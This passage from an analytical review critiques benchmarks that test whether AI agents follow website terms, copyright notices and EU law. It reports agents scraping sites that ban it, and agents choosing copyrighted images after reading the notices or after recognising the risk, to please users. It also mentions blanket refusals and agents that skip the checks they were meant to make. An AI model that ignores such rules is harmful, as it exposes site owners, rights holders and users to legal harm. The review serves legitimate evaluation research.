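Imperial and colleagues report that the requests with links and warnings raised people's compliance from 48.9% to 65.1%, a statistically significant increase. Their test treats each group's 450 decisions as independent, but the same person's 15 decisions tend to be alike. By the researchers' own estimate, the 450 decisions are about as informative as 79 independent ones. Dividing their test statistic of 24.19 by 5.69, the ratio of 450 to 79, gives 4.25, and a result at least that large would occur by chance about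 12% of the time. The increase may be real, but the study is too small to establish it.

When they had links, people opened the terms 38.9% of the time, less often than agents did. Those who read the terms complied in 67.1% of their decisions, compared with 55.7% for those who did not. The paper takes this as evidence that people act on what they read. But the study did not assign anyone to read the terms, so the difference may also arise because cautious people are more likely both to read them and to comply.

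### Whether the terms are binding

ScrapeBench scores compliance against an answer key that defines prohibition broadly. The researchers instructed GPT-5.2 to label a site as prohibited if its terms banned copying or reproducing content, even if they never mentioned scraping or bots. An ordinary copyright notice could meet that test. They reason that scraping involves copying, but so does opening a page in a browser, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether such a notice forbids an automated visit.

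The researchers checked 15% of the labels by hand and agreed with 97.9% of those for the terms and 98.9% of those for robots.txt, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. This shows that the labels follow the researchers' criteria, but not whether a court would use the same criteria. The researchers also dropped sites that allow scraping only under certain conditions, such as non-commercial use, which removed some of the most disputable cases.

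Courts have disagreed about when terms like these apply. Imperial and colleagues cite several American cases:

- In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court held a company to a website's terms because it knew about them and kept collecting data.
- In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), another appeals court doubted that scraping public pages violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. A trial judge later found that the same scraping had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the companies settled.
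- In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge decided that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not cover someone who scraped public pages without logging in. The ruling does not bind other courts.

The agents in ScrapeBench also visited public pages without logging in. The terms are the only source of the ban on 1,024 of the 1,626 prohibited sites (63%), so the *Bright Data* question could arise for most of them.

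In the newest case, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser with an agent that can log into customers' Amazon accounts and place orders. A trial judge barred the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court lifted the ban on August 4. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers under the anti-hacking law. Comet works through the customer's own browser, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

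The ruling did not settle whether Comet broke Amazon's terms. The court left room for contract claims, according to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), and it limited its decision to the evidence before it. In September it left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On December 1 the trial judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

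The benchmark's strongest warning told agents that ignoring the rules might violate the anti-hacking law. The decision makes that warning less accurate, at least for agents like Comet. The court relied on how Comet works, so an agent that fetches pages from its developer's own servers might still be in a different position. Under the approach that Kolt and colleagues describe, the agent would check whether a person who did the same thing would be breaking the law, so it would not matter much that the law treats the customer as responsible.

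ScrapeBench is better evidence of whether agents respect a website owner's stated wishes than of whether they obey the law, and Imperial and colleagues do not claim that any run was illegal. The 501 sites that ban scraping in both documents would make a stronger test of legal compliance than the 1,024 whose robots.txt does not ban it. The researchers have released their labels and results, so others could score the two groups separately.

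### Choosing images by their license

In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) gave agents a task they could always complete lawfully. An agent chose an image for a website, a product such as a T-shirt, or a presentation to investors. Half of the 200 images were public-domain images from the US National Park Service, and the rest came from a commercial photo library. The researchers paired images that looked alike, so an agent had to open an image's metadata, the information stored with the file, to see its copyright notice.

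A lawful image was always available, so an agent could not score well by refusing to work. Agents completed more than 98% of the tasks, so their results differed almost entirely in whether they chose a lawful image. The table shows how often four of the 11 models chose a copyrighted image, averaged over the three tasks.

| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry | Told not to worry about licenses |
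|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.4% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.6% | 10.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 13.3% | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50.0% | 24.6% | 54.2% | 65.7% |
| People | 36.3% | 2.2% | 35.8% | 47.6% |

Someone who picked images at random would choose a copyrighted one 50% of the time. Llama-4-Scout's result with the first prompt is therefore what one would expect from an agent that ignored copyright completely. If an agent obeys the notice in a share c of runs and otherwise picks at random, its violation rate is:

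violation rate = (1 − c) × 50%

On this simple model, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the notices in about 23% of runs when nobody mentioned copyright and 78% when told to respect it. The agent was able to follow the notices but mostly did so only when asked.

All seven proprietary models chose fewer copyrighted images when the user told them not to worry about licenses than when the user didn't mention licenses. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright may prompt a model to check, which would also fit the ScrapeBench results for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. The four models with downloadable weights chose more copyrighted images when told not to worry. Obedience to the user does not easily explain Llama-4-Scout's rate of 65.7%, because permission to ignore licenses is no reason to prefer copyrighted images. The commercial photos may have looked slightly better, since the researchers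 matched the pairs only approximately.

People who were told to respect copyright chose copyrighted images less often than any model did. Judging from the percentages, only about 15 people took part in each combination of task and prompt, and one of the roughly 44 people given that instruction chose a copyrighted image. The Wilson interval for one in 44 runs from 0.4% to about 12%, which includes the best models' rates of 10% to 11%, so people's lead over those models is less certain than their lead over weaker ones.

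Hui and colleagues also read the records of 100 violations by three models. In about 45, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25, it read the notice but chose the image anyway, because it had lost track of which images were restricted or assumed the user had already bought the rights. In about 10 more, it recognized the risk but put the user's wishes first. The remaining errors did not fit a pattern.

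The agents had some reason to assume that the user had bought the rights. A copyright notice names the owner but doesn't say who has a license, and companies often keep licensed photos in their project folders. None of the six tools let an agent ask. The agents could still easily have chosen the public-domain alternative, which was safer, but these violations are more open to dispute than those in which the agent recognized the risk and went ahead.

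### Office requests under EU law

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests rules that are harder to apply than a copyright notice. The researchers wrote 60 ordinary workplace requests and had a language model expand them to 600, covering data protection, discrimination, consumer protection, competition, copyright and scientific misconduct. An agent carries out each request by calling a software tool, whose settings it can fill in lawfully or unlawfully. For instance, an agent asked to contact customers might have to choose whether to include those who never consented. A program compares the settings with a key based on EU legislation.

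The seven models' rates of lawful calls ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's text gives this gap as 27.4 points, but the rates it reports differ by 17.2. The 95% intervals are about 16 to 19 points wide, so most of the ranking could be due to chance. Rates near 50% are also hard to interpret without a score for random choices, because many settings have only a few possible values. An agent that guessed at a single yes/no setting would be right half the time.

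Lichkovski and colleagues discarded every trial in which the agent did not call the required tool, which left only about 30% of trials in the worst category. They attribute the losses to the quality of the expanded requests, but the filter would also remove trials in which an agent refused to do something unlawful. Suppose an agent declines 60 of 100 requests for legal reasons and makes 20 lawful and 20 unlawful calls in the rest. Its legality rate would be 50%, although it acted unlawfully in only 20% of the trials.

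The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the relevant EU articles and told it to comply, but its legality rate hardly changed. On ScrapeBench, pasting in the rules raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance from 16.6% to 75.2%. The models are different, so the two results do not isolate the cause, but the kind of rule probably matters. An agent can apply a ban on automated access directly, but even with the text of an EU data protection article, it may still have to work out whether a general principle covers a particular setting. Supplying the right statutes also improved the German exam essays only slightly.

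### Checking whether the rule caused the choice

If the same ScrapeBench runs had been scored only on retrieval, GPT-5.2 would have received 100% for finding robots.txt, and an agent that read a copyright notice and then ignored it would have received full credit. Recording what agents do reveals these failures. It also shows the effect of a user's wording, which can change what an agent does with a rule even when the rule is the same and just as easy to find.

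Judging only the action can also make a lucky choice look like compliance. In about 45 of the 100 copyright violations that Hui and colleagues examined, the agent had never looked at the metadata. If such agents chose blindly between similar images, about as many of their choices must have been lawful by chance, and the benchmark counted those as compliance. For this reason, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* that compliance depends on the whole process, including whether the agent checked what it was supposed to check.

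Researchers could test whether an agent follows a rule or complies by chance by changing only the rule. In Copyright-Bench, they could swap the copyright notices within each pair of images. An agent that follows the notices would switch to the other image, while one that chooses by appearance would pick the same image again. For ScrapeBench, they could paste in a site's terms with and without the sentence that bans scraping. An agent that follows the rule would refuse only when the ban was there, while Claude's blanket refusals would stay the same.
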